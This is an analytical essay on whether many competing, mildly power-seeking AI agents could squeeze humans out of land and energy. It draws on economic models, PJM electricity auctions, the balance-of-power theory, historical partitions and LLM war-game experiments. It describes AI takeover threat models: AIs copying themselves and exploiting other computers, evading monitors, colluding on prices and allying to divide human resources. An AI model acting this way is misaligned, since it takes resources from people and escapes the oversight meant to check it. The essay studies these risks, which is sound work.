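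Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions don't determine which traits will spread. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, because dogs differ, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But humans decide which dogs breed, and for many breeds they have chosen gentle, obedient animals and killed aggressive ones. Developers have the same kind of control over AIs, so a model that deceived its users or tried to dominate them would ordinarily have fewer successors.

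Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition changes this. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid dangerous airlines. Security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has also become safer despite commercial competition. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has more uses than a reactor and that its workings are harder to understand, which makes it harder to regulate. But they see no reason why these differences should produce selfish AIs.

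The dog comparison is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AIs. It is a weaker reply to the worry that competition will squeeze humans, because breeders select for what they themselves want. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe", and give fighting dogs and military AIs as examples. A less dramatic example is a mildly power-seeking purchasing agent that always secures a little more electricity than its company needs. The company may well be pleased with it and order more agents like it. The agent is obedient, but it leaves less electricity for people who had no part in choosing it.

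Airline passengers reward safety because they are on the plane, but competition for passengers doesn't reduce the noise that keeps people under the flight path awake, because those people don't buy the tickets. Similarly, regulators do more to protect people living near nuclear plants than customers do by choosing safer electricity suppliers.

Mohseni's formula counts any loss to a misaligned variant as a penalty, including being retired by its developer or abandoned by its customers. If developers retire every misaligned variant they catch, the penalty is 1. With detection at 0.4 and a human share of 0.1, the tipping point then rises from a half to three-quarters, which supports Boudry and Friederich's optimism. But a variant that benefits its owner by taking too much from third parties may face no penalty, in which case it would invade any population that left humans anything.

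### Who is doing the breeding?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AIs copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing time and money. Such AIs would "go feral", and natural selection could then produce AIs that seek to dominate and resist being switched off.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich about how easily one could turn into the other. Breeding AIs for intelligence might make them harder to control, whereas breeding animals for milk or wool didn't have that effect. Anyone can also copy and modify an AI once its developer has published its inner workings, so many different people now do the selecting.

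In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. Breeders can also direct selection without a central plan. Thousands of people bred dogs and crops this way, and their varied aims produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind.

That variety would help only if the breeders wanted different things from the wider world. Dog owners who disagree about ears and tails may still all want a dog that guards their property. Owners of AI agents could want them for tasks as different as poetry and pesticide design and still all prefer an agent that gets them slightly more computing power.

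Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can test only how a complex AI behaves, and such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't attribute this copying to evolution, but it would make a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible.

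They also compare imperfect control of AIs to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. The comparison suggests that the detection rate of Mohseni's monitors may fall from 0.4, because the misaligned variants that survive will tend to be those that are hard to detect. In the example with a penalty of 0.5, misaligned variants can invade once detection drops below 0.2, even if the monitors come from outside.

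Boudry accepts that some AIs will probably go feral eventually but expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs help hunt down the others. This version of the argument that rivals hold each other in check is plausible for AIs that break into computers, since everyone wants to stop them, but it doesn't apply to obedient AIs whose owners don't want to stop them.

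### If AIs want only so much

Mohseni argues that economic growth wouldn't in itself give AIs a reason to support humans. Mohseni accepts the objection that if an economy becomes a thousand times larger, a tiny fraction of it might be enough for everyone. But a fully independent AI that doesn't care about humans, and that humans can't hurt, still loses a little by leaving them anything.

Growth does reduce how much an AI has to care. Let α be the weight an AI gives to human well-being, with 1 − α left for its own goal. Each extra unit of resources is worth κ to that goal, and when humans are at the baseline it adds *h* to their well-being. A fully independent AI with all the bargaining power will take humans above the baseline only if α*h* is greater than (1 − α)κ, which means

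α > κ/(κ + h).

If resources are ten times as productive in human hands as before AI, *h* is about 3.7. With κ at 100, the AI must give human well-being a weight of more than 0.96, and with κ at 10,000, more than 0.9996. Mohseni warns that the exact figures depend on the units, but in any units the requirement approaches perfect alignment if κ grows without limit and *h* doesn't. If productivity in human hands always equals κ, a weight of about 0.73 remains enough. Mohseni doubts that productivity could keep up with κ forever, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

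The calculation also assumes that AIs have insatiable goals. A mildly power-seeking AI might not. If an extra unit of resources is worth only a limited amount to it, however capable it becomes, then the weight it must give to humans is limited too. Mohseni tested this across thousands of combinations of assumptions. Where AIs were very independent, had great bargaining power and could do humans a lot of damage, the median weight required was 0.98 if goals were insatiable and 0.51 if they weren't. (The second figure isn't zero because an AI with limited wants may still want something that humans have.)

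Mohseni accepts that an AI that neither needed humans nor cared about them would still leave them at their pre-AI baseline if it could get everything it wanted without touching anything of theirs. But avoiding violence would not be enough, since humans can also fall below the baseline when AIs outbid them for land, energy and materials.

Mohseni mostly treats AI as a single party when discussing satiable goals, and so leaves out Bales's point about many modest agents. In the valley of 1,000 hectares, ten contenders that each want only 10 hectares would leave the farmers 900, but a hundred such contenders would leave them nothing.

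## Can humans be outbid without anything being taken from them?

The contenders in the valley could buy every hectare without theft or force, at a price the farmers were glad to accept. The farmers might retire rich, but anyone who rented a field, or bought food grown on one, would then be competing with buyers who had more money.

In an invented example, a town's power station produces 100 units of electricity a day and can't produce more. Households buy all of it at $10 a unit. Then AI agents arrive, for whom each unit is worth $60. They can get electricity only if the price rises enough for households to use less, and here it rises by $1 for every unit that households give up. If the agents buy *X* units in all, everyone pays 10 + *X* per unit, and an agent that buys *x* units gains

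x(60 − (10 + X)) = x(50 − X).

This is the earlier commons game, with a rising price instead of a falling water table. Each of *n* agents buys 50/(*n* + 1) units.

| Agents | Each buys | Price per unit | Left for households | Households' daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $10 | 100 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 25 | $35 | 75 | $2,625 |
| 4 | 10 | $50 | 60 | $3,000 |
| 9 | 5 | $55 | 55 | $3,025 |

As before, adding agents reduces what each one takes but increases their total. With nine agents, none has more than 5% of the supply, yet households pay three times their old bill for just over half the electricity. If nothing else in their lives has improved, they are below what Mohseni calls the pre-AI baseline, even though nobody has broken a rule or wished them harm.

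These agents also have a limit. They won't pay more than $60, so households always keep at least 50 units. But if better software made a unit worth $110 to them, a large enough number of agents would leave households almost nothing.

Economists call this kind of loss a pecuniary externality, meaning harm to others that comes only through prices. They usually don't count it as waste, because sellers gain what buyers lose by paying more, but people who only buy are still worse off.

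### Would wages keep up?

Higher prices matter less if people also earn more. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that most people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better than humans at every task, as long as computing power stayed scarce.

In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by handling an hour-long medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same unit could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. To complete the example, suppose the doctor would produce only $50 as an engineer.

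| | AI produces | Human produces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does medicine, human does engineering | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI does engineering, human does medicine | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as good at medicine, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine. The human gives up very little by practising medicine, and so has what economists call a comparative advantage in it. Even people who are worse than AI at everything have a comparative advantage in something.

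A second unit of computing power wouldn't necessarily replace the doctor either, because engineering is a better use for it as long as more engineering is worth $2,000. Smith thinks this will continue however much computing power there is, because a richer society will find ever more valuable things to do with it.

Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. Smith himself makes an exception for energy, because humans and AI both need it, whereas only AI needs computing power. If the owners of AI can get more computing power just by using more energy, they may bid up the price of energy until people can't afford fuel or even food.

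Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone earns $50 a day and needs 100 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, counting what goes into food, heating and manufactured goods. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, this energy costs $10. If computers can turn each kilowatt-hour into $1 of output, competing bidders will push the price towards $1, and the same energy will cost nearly $100. Even though this person still has a comparative advantage, they can no longer afford the energy they need to live on $50 a day.

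Smith likewise says horses declined because they took up urban land and human effort that people could use more profitably once they had motor vehicles. In a milder case affecting people, agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

Smith doubts that AI will go this far. Computing power requires chip factories as well as energy, and the cost of a factory doubles about every four years, so computing power may stay scarce for reasons that don't affect the food supply. Smith also expects governments to intervene before people starve. But Smith opens the 2026 repost of the essay by warning that AI could "gobble up all the land and energy", and supports some kind of legal limit on data centres.

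### When computers can do all the work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. A worker's pay then can't stay above the cost of the computing that would replace that worker. If *c* is the amount of computing needed and *A* is what one unit of computing adds to output, the highest possible wage is

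W = A × c.

In Smith's example, a fifth of a unit of computing power can do $200 worth of a doctor's work. If a unit costs $2,000, replacing the doctor costs $400, so the doctor keeps the job. If the price falls to $500, replacing the doctor costs only $100, and the doctor can't charge more than that.

The two economists therefore disagree about the value of computing power. Smith expects it to rise without limit as society gets richer. In Restrepo's model, when computing power limits automation, its value per unit falls towards a fixed level as the supply grows. Wages there eventually stop growing while the economy continues to grow. If all human work is equivalent to 10 units of computing and machines supply another 90, workers receive 10% of income. If the machines' supply grows to 9,990 units, workers receive 0.1%, even if their wages haven't changed.

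Restrepo proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, even if their wages had stopped growing. If 1% of them moved to a zone without AI, they could work as they used to and produce as much as they used to earn. If the economy is already efficient, the move can't raise total output, so these workers must have been producing at least that much outside the zone. In a competitive market, they would have been earning at least that much too.

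This proof fails if production also needs other finite resources. The people in the zone would have to bid against the AI economy for land and energy, so they couldn't carry on as before. Restrepo expects the damage to be limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of these resources and because people own land as well as their labour. Wages and rents combined would still rise.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how much a finite resource can affect wages alone. In their model, machines can do a growing fraction of tasks and people do the rest. Automation first raises wages by making the economy more productive, then lowers them because too many workers are left for too few tasks. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

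Wages can avoid this fall if some tasks always remain for people and capital accumulates fast enough. In one scenario, machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise for ever. Korinek and Suh then add a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, and that accounts for a tenth of all income. With this addition, wages peak after about ten years. After about 25, human labour is no longer scarce and earns no more than equivalent machinery, even though some tasks still require people.

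Their equations also imply something about what wages can buy. Let *K* be the quantity of machines, *L* the quantity of labour, *M* the quantity of the fixed resource and 1 − α that resource's share of income. Once labour is no longer scarce, the wage *w* divided by the rent *Q* on a unit of the resource is

w/Q = αM / ((1 − α)(K + L)).

If *K* + *L* grows tenfold and the fixed resource has a tenth of income, total output grows about eightfold and the wage falls by about a fifth. But because rent has risen so much, an hour's work pays for the use of only a tenth as much land. (The accumulation of machines eventually stops in this model, so the decline stops too.)

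Neither model includes an AI with goals of its own. Both assume a competitive market, in which no firm is large enough to keep prices down by buying less. The town comes closer to such a market as the number of agents grows.

### Who is bidding for electricity now?

AI companies are already bidding against households for electricity. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC. It holds capacity auctions, in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results.

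| Year of supply | Price per megawatt per day | Value of capacity bought | Reserve above expected peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% |

The elevenfold rise since 2024/25 exaggerates the change, because that year's price was unusually low. The price for 2018/19 was $164.77, about half the latest one. But a cap held the price down in the last three auctions. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the cap reduced costs by $13.1 billion in the first two of those auctions, Utility Dive reports.

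Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, reports the monitor's estimate that data centres accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. BTW Media gives the monitor's figures as 46% over the four auctions and 38% in the latest one. Data centres don't pay all of this, because the higher price also applies to other customers, as it did in the invented town. Data centres also do many things besides AI, so these figures overstate the effect of AI companies alone.

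Some of the increase has reached households. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi et al., 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, estimates that the state's average electricity bills rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025 and attributes the rise partly to capacity prices. New Jersey is especially exposed because it relies on PJM's markets for its electricity. Capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are part of a household's bill, and suppliers with their own power stations or long-term contracts can avoid the auction price (PJM, 2026). For 2026/27, PJM (2025) expected modest increases in wholesale costs in most areas and decreases in some.

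PJM attributes its shortage of capacity to problems in global supply chains as well as data-centre demand. Lahvis and colleagues add that permits and suitable sites are hard to get, and that investors hesitate to build because they don't know how much demand will materialise or what rules future auctions will have. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM itself. They estimate that errors in its model of the grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027, though their firm sells a competing model.

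These explanations can all be partly right, and their shares need not add up to 100%. When supply is tight, a small change in supply or demand can change the price a lot. Removing some data centres would lower it, and so would building more power stations or correcting an error that made PJM buy too much. The monitor's 46% is an estimate of what would happen without data centres, and it doesn't rule out other causes of the same costs.

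The bidders in this market are companies run by people. Their purchases show how rival buyers can raise a price for everyone without meaning to hurt households, but they are not evidence about the motives of AI agents.

### Can supply catch up?

High prices should encourage companies to build power stations, and in July 2025 PJM announced that supply was responding. A year later, the response still looked small. The latest auction brought in 525 megawatts of new or expanded generation, while the amount PJM needed rose by about 3,600 megawatts. Julia Hoos, an energy analyst quoted in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), concludes that the current system doesn't work to bring in new capacity.

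One reason is that an auction guarantees a price for only one year, which does little to reassure anyone building a plant that will take many years to pay for itself. The cap that shelters households may also prolong the shortage. PJM acknowledges that a cap can reduce investment, and therefore supply.

How long a shortage lasts depends on the resource. Korinek and Suh expect chips and the equipment that makes them to be scarce in the short term, but companies can build more of both. For example, data centres, phones and personal computers all need memory chips. If AI companies outbid phone makers for these chips, phones become more expensive until chip manufacturers add enough capacity. A shortage of land can last longer because companies can't make more of it when prices rise.

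### Who pays, and who collects?

Rules about who pays can protect households even while supply is short. According to BTW Media, the market monitor wants new data centres either to bring their own generation or to buy it separately under 15-year contracts. PJM has proposed letting large users connect if they operate flexibly when the grid is strained. It also plans a special purchase of extra capacity, but Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that the purchase's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts.

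With the right rules, new demand can even lower other people's bills. Suppose a grid costs $500 million a year to maintain and its customers use 1,000 megawatts, so they pay $500,000 per megawatt. A new data centre uses another 250 megawatts and pays $125 million at the same rate. If connecting it adds only $50 million a year to the grid's costs, everyone's rate can fall to $440,000. If it adds $200 million and everyone shares the cost, the rate rises to $560,000. Charging the data centre for the upgrades it needs would prevent that increase.

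Data centres and households still compete when their bills are separate. A data centre that builds its own gas-fired plant needs the same equipment as a utility building one for households. Lahvis and colleagues say that high global demand for this equipment has already made new gas plants much more expensive. So even if a rule keeps the cost of a data centre's plant off household bills, households could still pay more for the plants built to serve them.

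Households can also gain from a higher price if they own what the bidders are buying. In the invented town with nine agents, the power station takes in $5,500 a day instead of $1,000. Households that own the whole station come out ahead because they sell 45 units for more than those units were worth to them. If they own none of it, they lose the equivalent of about $3,490 a day, counting both the higher price of what they still use and the value of what they give up. They break even if they own about 78% of the station.

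That figure treats all households as one. A retired couple with shares in the power station may do well while a tenant with no savings can't pay the heating bill. Restrepo's reassurance that wages and rents together would rise has the same limitation, since many people earn wages and few collect much rent. Restrepo suggests redistributing the gains through a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns widely.

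Smith assumes that humans own AI and receive its profits, and lists as a concern that AI might come to own its means of production. When PJM's capacity price rises, the extra money goes to power companies, and through them to human shareholders, taxpayers or customers. If AI agents owned the power stations, households would pay the higher price to the same agents outbidding them.

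## Would rival AIs divide the resources among themselves?

Agents that bid against each other for electricity raise the price for themselves as well as for households, so they could gain by agreeing to stop. In the invented town, nine competing agents each gain $25 a day. If they bought as one, they would take 25 units instead of 45, pay $35 a unit instead of $55, and gain about $69 each. Households would also do better, since they would keep 75 units at the lower price, and only the owners of the power station would lose.

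That is an agreement about how much to take. Rivals can also agree about who takes what, and that kind of agreement is much less likely to help humans. In the contest model described earlier, two contenders who fight over a prize of 100 each expect to gain 25, but if they split it equally, each gets 50. Ten contenders each expect to gain 1 from fighting and 10 from an equal split. If the prize is a person's farm, that person loses it whether the contenders fight over it or split it.

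### Who gets to bargain?

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could agree to divide the resources without any loyalty to one another. Powerful parties talk to each other faster and more often than they talk to the weak, so they have more chances to adjust a deal in their own favour. Its examples are oligarchs who hate and fear one another but still exploit the same population, and colonial powers that had fought each other for generations.

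It illustrates this with a story about a tribe whose land attracts two hostile industrial nations. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, and the nation considers it. But the nation meets its enemy many times about other matters before it next meets the tribe. It hints at the offer to win a point in those talks, which makes the enemy suspicious and the trap less likely to work. The two nations may also want a trade treaty that is worth more to them than anything the tribe can provide. Eventually the enemy makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the land.

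An invented example shows why speed might matter so much. Humans hold 20 units of a resource, and any two of three parties (two AIs and the humans) can impose a division on the third. The AIs plan to take 10 each. The humans can offer the first AI 11 to change sides, and keep 9. The second AI can then offer the first AI 12, and the humans can respond with an offer to the second AI. The bargaining has no natural end, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the others a better deal, so the result depends on who makes the last offer. If each AI can make a hundred offers in the time humans need to make one, and the bargaining stops at a random moment, humans will have made the last offer about once in 200 times.

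Being left out does make humans willing to ally with an AI for a small share. An AI that has promised its rival 10 of 20 units could promise the humans 1 instead and keep 19. This is probably the best reason to think an AI might want humans as an ally. But the AI has to close the deal before its rival finds out and improves its own offer, and humans are slow to close deals.

### Could the rivals trust each other?

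A promise to share means little if the side making it can take everything later. The post describes two ways very advanced AIs might overcome this problem.

Rival AIs might reason alike, which would help them agree to divide the resources among themselves. If there are best methods of reasoning and all advanced AIs find them, each AI could predict the others as you could predict an exact copy of yourself. An AI that decided to honour a deal could infer that the others had decided the same. Humans don't reason this way, so the AIs couldn't predict them and would leave them out of the deal.

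Good reasoning alone may not be enough to make AIs keep a deal, since two AIs that predict each other perfectly may each correctly predict that the other will cheat. The post replies that if every AI planned to cheat, there would be no deal and all of them would be worse off, so good reasoners wouldn't plan to cheat. That seems more convincing for near-copies of equal strength than for a pair in which one AI is much stronger and could do well by cheating even if the other expected it.

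The other way is to merge. The AIs could build a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own, and hand over all their resources to it. Nobody would then have to trust a rival, because there would be no rivals left. The AIs would have to state their goals precisely and check that the successor had them. According to the post, one of them might try to sabotage the successor during construction, but AIs should cope with this at least as well as people cope with treaties. Humans couldn't join such an agreement, because they can't yet state their values precisely or check those of an AI. An AI that had solved this problem could explain the solution to them, but that would add another party to share the resources with.

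A merger would also end the multipolar world by combining the many AIs into one. That would defeat the purpose of people who want many AIs so that none can dominate.

Mildly power-seeking AIs probably don't need an elaborate arrangement to divide resources. Two agents that bid in the same auctions every day can each avoid bidding on what the other wants most, and each will soon notice if the other stops doing the same. Language models have already kept prices high together in pricing experiments. The agents don't need to agree on a plan for humans either, as long as neither fights over what the other takes.

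### Reasons to break ranks

The more AIs there are in a conspiracy, the smaller the reward needed to persuade one to reveal it, because each expects a smaller share. Suppose ten AIs plan to take 100 units of resources from humans and share them equally. Each expects 10, so humans could promise 15 to the first AI that reveals the plan and still keep 85. If there are only two AIs, each expects 50, and humans would have to promise more than half of the 100 units. This works only if humans can stop the plan once they know about it and the informer believes they will keep their promise. It doesn't work against ten AIs that are buying land openly.

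Many AIs might also have good reasons to prefer things as they are. An AI that manages shipping for a company relies on working ports, courts and customers, and could lose more in an upheaval than it would gain from its share of the seized resources. Such AIs might well resist a violent takeover, but they have less reason to resist a slow division of resources in which the ports stay open.

A commenter objects that the post imagines AIs with unlimited time to think about one another, which isn't how engineers build large systems. Most software receives a short request, answers it and keeps no memory of it. An AI that works like this might check the treatment of a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building. It wouldn't know who had asked or whether anyone was watching, and it wouldn't remember earlier favours. The commenter claims that this design makes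 collusion much harder, but not that it is foolproof.

That reply works for AIs that answer one question at a time. But an agent that buys a company's electricity all year has to remember prices and suppliers, and would do the job better if it also remembered how its rivals bid.

### When would humans decide the outcome?

Members of an AI coalition may worry about what will happen to them after the humans are defeated. Whether this worry helps humans depends on how strength is divided among the AIs. The invented cases below have 100 units of strength in total, and a side needs more than 50 to win.

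| The AIs hold | Humans hold | Can humans decide who wins? | If the AIs divide the humans' 4 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48, 48 | 4 | Yes, by joining either AI | 50, 50: a tie |
| 40, 35, 21 | 4 | No, any two AIs win without them | 42, 36, 22: any two still beat the third |
| 48, 26, 22 | 4 | Yes, by joining the largest or the other two | 50, 27, 23: the largest ties with the other two |
| 51, 45 | 4 | No, the first AI wins alone | The first AI can take everything |

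With two AIs at 48, humans are in the same position as the contender with 2 units in the earlier example of 49, 49 and 2. The AIs also have a reason to keep humans around. If they divide the humans' holdings equally, the two AIs are exactly tied, and whichever then grows slightly faster can destroy the other. An AI that fears it might grow more slowly would be wise to keep humans as a possible ally.

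If three AIs hold 40, 35 and 21 units and humans hold 4, the humans have no influence. Each AI can find an ally among the other two, and still could after all three had divided up what humans have. The fear of being next may well keep these AIs from destroying each other. If the two largest eliminated the smallest, the weaker of the two would face the stronger alone, so it should refuse to take part. But this fear doesn't protect the humans, because eliminating them would not make any of the AIs less safe.

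In general, humans can decide the outcome only if they hold more than the gap between the two sides in at least one possible split of the AIs. With three AIs holding 40, 35 and 21 units, the most even split is 40 against 56, so humans would need more than 16 units. A squeeze can push them below that level before anyone thinks of attacking them. Suppose humans start with 30 units and the AIs buy half of these in proportion to their own size. Before the sale, humans could have decided any fight between the largest AI and the other two. Afterwards they can't, because they hold only 15 units and the gap has grown to about 18.5.

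In *System stability and the balance of power*, Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989) worked out a theory of this kind for states with no world government. Their book, *The Balance of Power*, distinguishes system stability, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty, from resource stability, in which wealth and power shift only because some economies grow faster than others. They conclude that both are possible.

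But the theory's protection applies only to essential states, meaning those that could turn at least one losing side into a winning one. Humans are essential in the first and third rows of the table and inessential in the second and fourth.

Even an essential state may have to give up resources to survive. It can defend itself by forming a coalition against its attackers, or by giving one of them enough to hold exactly half of all resources. With two AIs at 48, humans could give 2 of their 4 units to the first AI. It would then have 50, as much as it could have got by dividing the humans' holdings with its rival, so it would gain nothing by attacking, and the second AI would not let it go above 50. The system would count as stable because humans survive, but they would be much worse off, with half of what they started with.

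The review essay *Alliances, balance, and stability* (1991) doubts that real states use this second defence. It finds no historical case of a threatened state giving an aggressor half the power in the system, and notes that appeasement usually aims to make an aggressor less hostile, not stronger. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) also make only modest claims for a later version of the theory. They say they have found "at least one world" in which a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty, and compare that world to the frictionless planes of physics.

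Under the theory, humans also have a reason to worry about AIs that can make binding promises. With two AIs at 48, each AI's fear of facing the other alone protects the humans. If the two could merge, or could prove to each other that they would keep the peace, they would lose that fear and their reason to keep the humans.

### Poland and Africa

The partition of Poland shows how rivals can avoid a war by dividing a third party's territory. Prussia and Austria had fought each other in the Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763. A few years later, Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and Austria, alarmed, threatened to intervene. Frederick the Great of Prussia instead promoted a plan for all three powers to take land from Poland. In 1772 they took nearly a third of it. None of the three fell far behind the others, so the balance among them survived.

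The Poles did seek an ally among their neighbours, signing a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790. When Russia invaded two years later, Prussia declined to help. It had received a better offer, like the second nation in the story of the tribe, and in 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition of Poland. Austria rejoined them for the third partition in 1795, which took all the remaining territory.

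Fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 and agreed on how to recognise one another's claims to the African coast. European powers drew most of the continent's borders later, in bilateral treaties. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile, and then agreed on a line between their territories. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were independent.

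A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* objects that colonisers mostly fought one another and cooperated very little. Native peoples took sides in these wars, and the commenter thinks their choices mattered, pointing out that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Asked how often colonised peoples came out ahead, the commenter replies that they generally didn't, but their fates varied greatly.

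Both arguments are partly right. Colonial powers often fought each other, but they still took most of the land. Their wars sometimes helped people who could fight for themselves. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 partly because it had bought modern guns from Italy's rivals and from Italy itself.

### Living between two empires

The Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of Native American nations in what is now New York State, held the deciding position between the French and the English for decades. In 1701 they made separate agreements with both, and for much of the next sixty years they stayed neutral while each empire courted them with gifts and trade. After Britain won the Seven Years' War and France gave up Canada, the British had no rival to outbid and soon cut back on gifts.

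The American Revolution created a new pair of rivals and split the confederacy. Most of its nations sided with Britain, but the 1783 peace treaty gave the United States the territory they lived in without mentioning them. The Oneida sided with the Americans, yet New York State still acquired most of their land over the next few decades. Being the deciding ally had greatly benefited the confederacy, but only while neither rival had won.

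Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 the two empires agreed to leave the central river basin around Bangkok alone, because each preferred an independent Siam to a border with the other. The agreement didn't cover the rest of the country. By 1909 Siam had given up Laos and western Cambodia to France and four Malay states to Britain. Siam is probably the best historical example of rivalry saving a weaker party, and its case also resembles the calculation in which humans survive by handing over half of what they have.

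### How often do buffer states survive?

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has counted cases of "state death", which is useful because a few memorable cases can support almost any view of rivalry. *The Return of Conquest?* defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Nearly half the states that existed in 1816 no longer do, according to the introduction to an interview with Fazal in E-International Relations, *Tanisha Fazal* (2014). From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average.

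*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. If rivals protected the states between them by holding each other in check, buffers should have been unusually safe. Knowt's study notes on the article put a buffer's risk of violent death in any given year at about 2.4 times that of other states. Having more power or more allies made little difference.

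A later study, *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), strongly supports the finding. It also tests the objection that territorial disputes might both turn a state into a buffer and cause its death, and finds no support for it. Buffers lost more of their wars, which helps explain why more of them died.

Fazal attributes the conquest of buffer states to rivals' fear of each other, which is almost the opposite of collusion. Each fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Both may prefer it to stay independent, but each would rather conquer it than let the other do so. Poland's neighbours divided it by agreement, but each also feared what the others would gain.

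So the ability to make binding promises could help humans or harm them. Suppose two AIs would both rather leave a human-owned power station alone, and each is thinking of seizing it only because the other might. A promise they could verify would protect the station. But if both want the electricity, the same ability would help them share it between themselves.

Fazal's *State Death* identifies rare exceptions in which something limits the neighbours' resources or their incentive to conquer. The period since 1945 is a much larger exception, because violent state death has almost stopped. The study notes list several possible reasons, including the Cold War standoff, the rising cost of occupying a country, and a norm against taking other states' territory.

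In the interview, given soon after Russia annexed Crimea, Fazal did not necessarily expect the norm to last. Fazal said Russia was "nibbling at parts of Ukraine" while trying to appear to obey the law, and guessed that Western countries would have responded much more strongly to an attempt to take all of Ukraine. A norm that prevents conquest but not small seizures would be of limited use against mildly power-seeking AIs, because they make only small seizures.

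### Where the comparison with AI fails

Most of a state's people can survive its end. Most Poles survived the partitions and went on farming under new rulers, who wanted their taxes and their sons for the army. Fazal's figures measure the loss of sovereignty, which is closest to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. They don't measure how well people lived afterwards. AIs that didn't need human labour would have less reason than Prussia did to keep the inhabitants fed.

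Humans also have an advantage that Poland lacked, because they are building their rivals. Developers can decide, at least at first, what an AI wants, how much it remembers and whether it can communicate with other AIs. Poland had no such control over Prussia. Humans also start with nearly all the resources, rather than 4 units in 100. The historical cases are therefore a better guide to what happens if humans wait until they are weak than to what they can achieve before then.

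The number of parties may also be very different. Three courts were few enough to negotiate the partition of Poland, but a hundred thousand small agents would find it much harder to agree on a division of resources and keep to it. However, if most of those agents are copies of a few models, there may be only a few parties.

The empires also divided territory deliberately. Frederick the Great had a plan for Poland, and British and French diplomats drew a line on a map after the standoff at Fashoda. But ten AI purchasing agents that each buy a little more land than they need could divide a valley without any of them planning or noticing the division.

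## What have experiments with competing AI agents found?

The purchasing agents in the valley are invented, but researchers can have real language models, such as GPT and Claude, play a game with written rules and record what they do. Chupilkin (May 2026) used this method in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* to study whether a third agent makes war more likely.

In each round, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing, without knowing the others' choices. An agent does best if it alone attacks, and worst if it does nothing while another attacks. All of them do better if nobody attacks than if everybody does. The first attack ends the game. If nobody attacks, the game stops after ten rounds, though the agents usually don't know this. Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each of four models in each of four conditions. In each game, copies of one model played each other. Three of the conditions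 appear below.

| Games ending in war | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81% | 43% |

In the remaining condition, two agents knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, and all 80 games ended in war.

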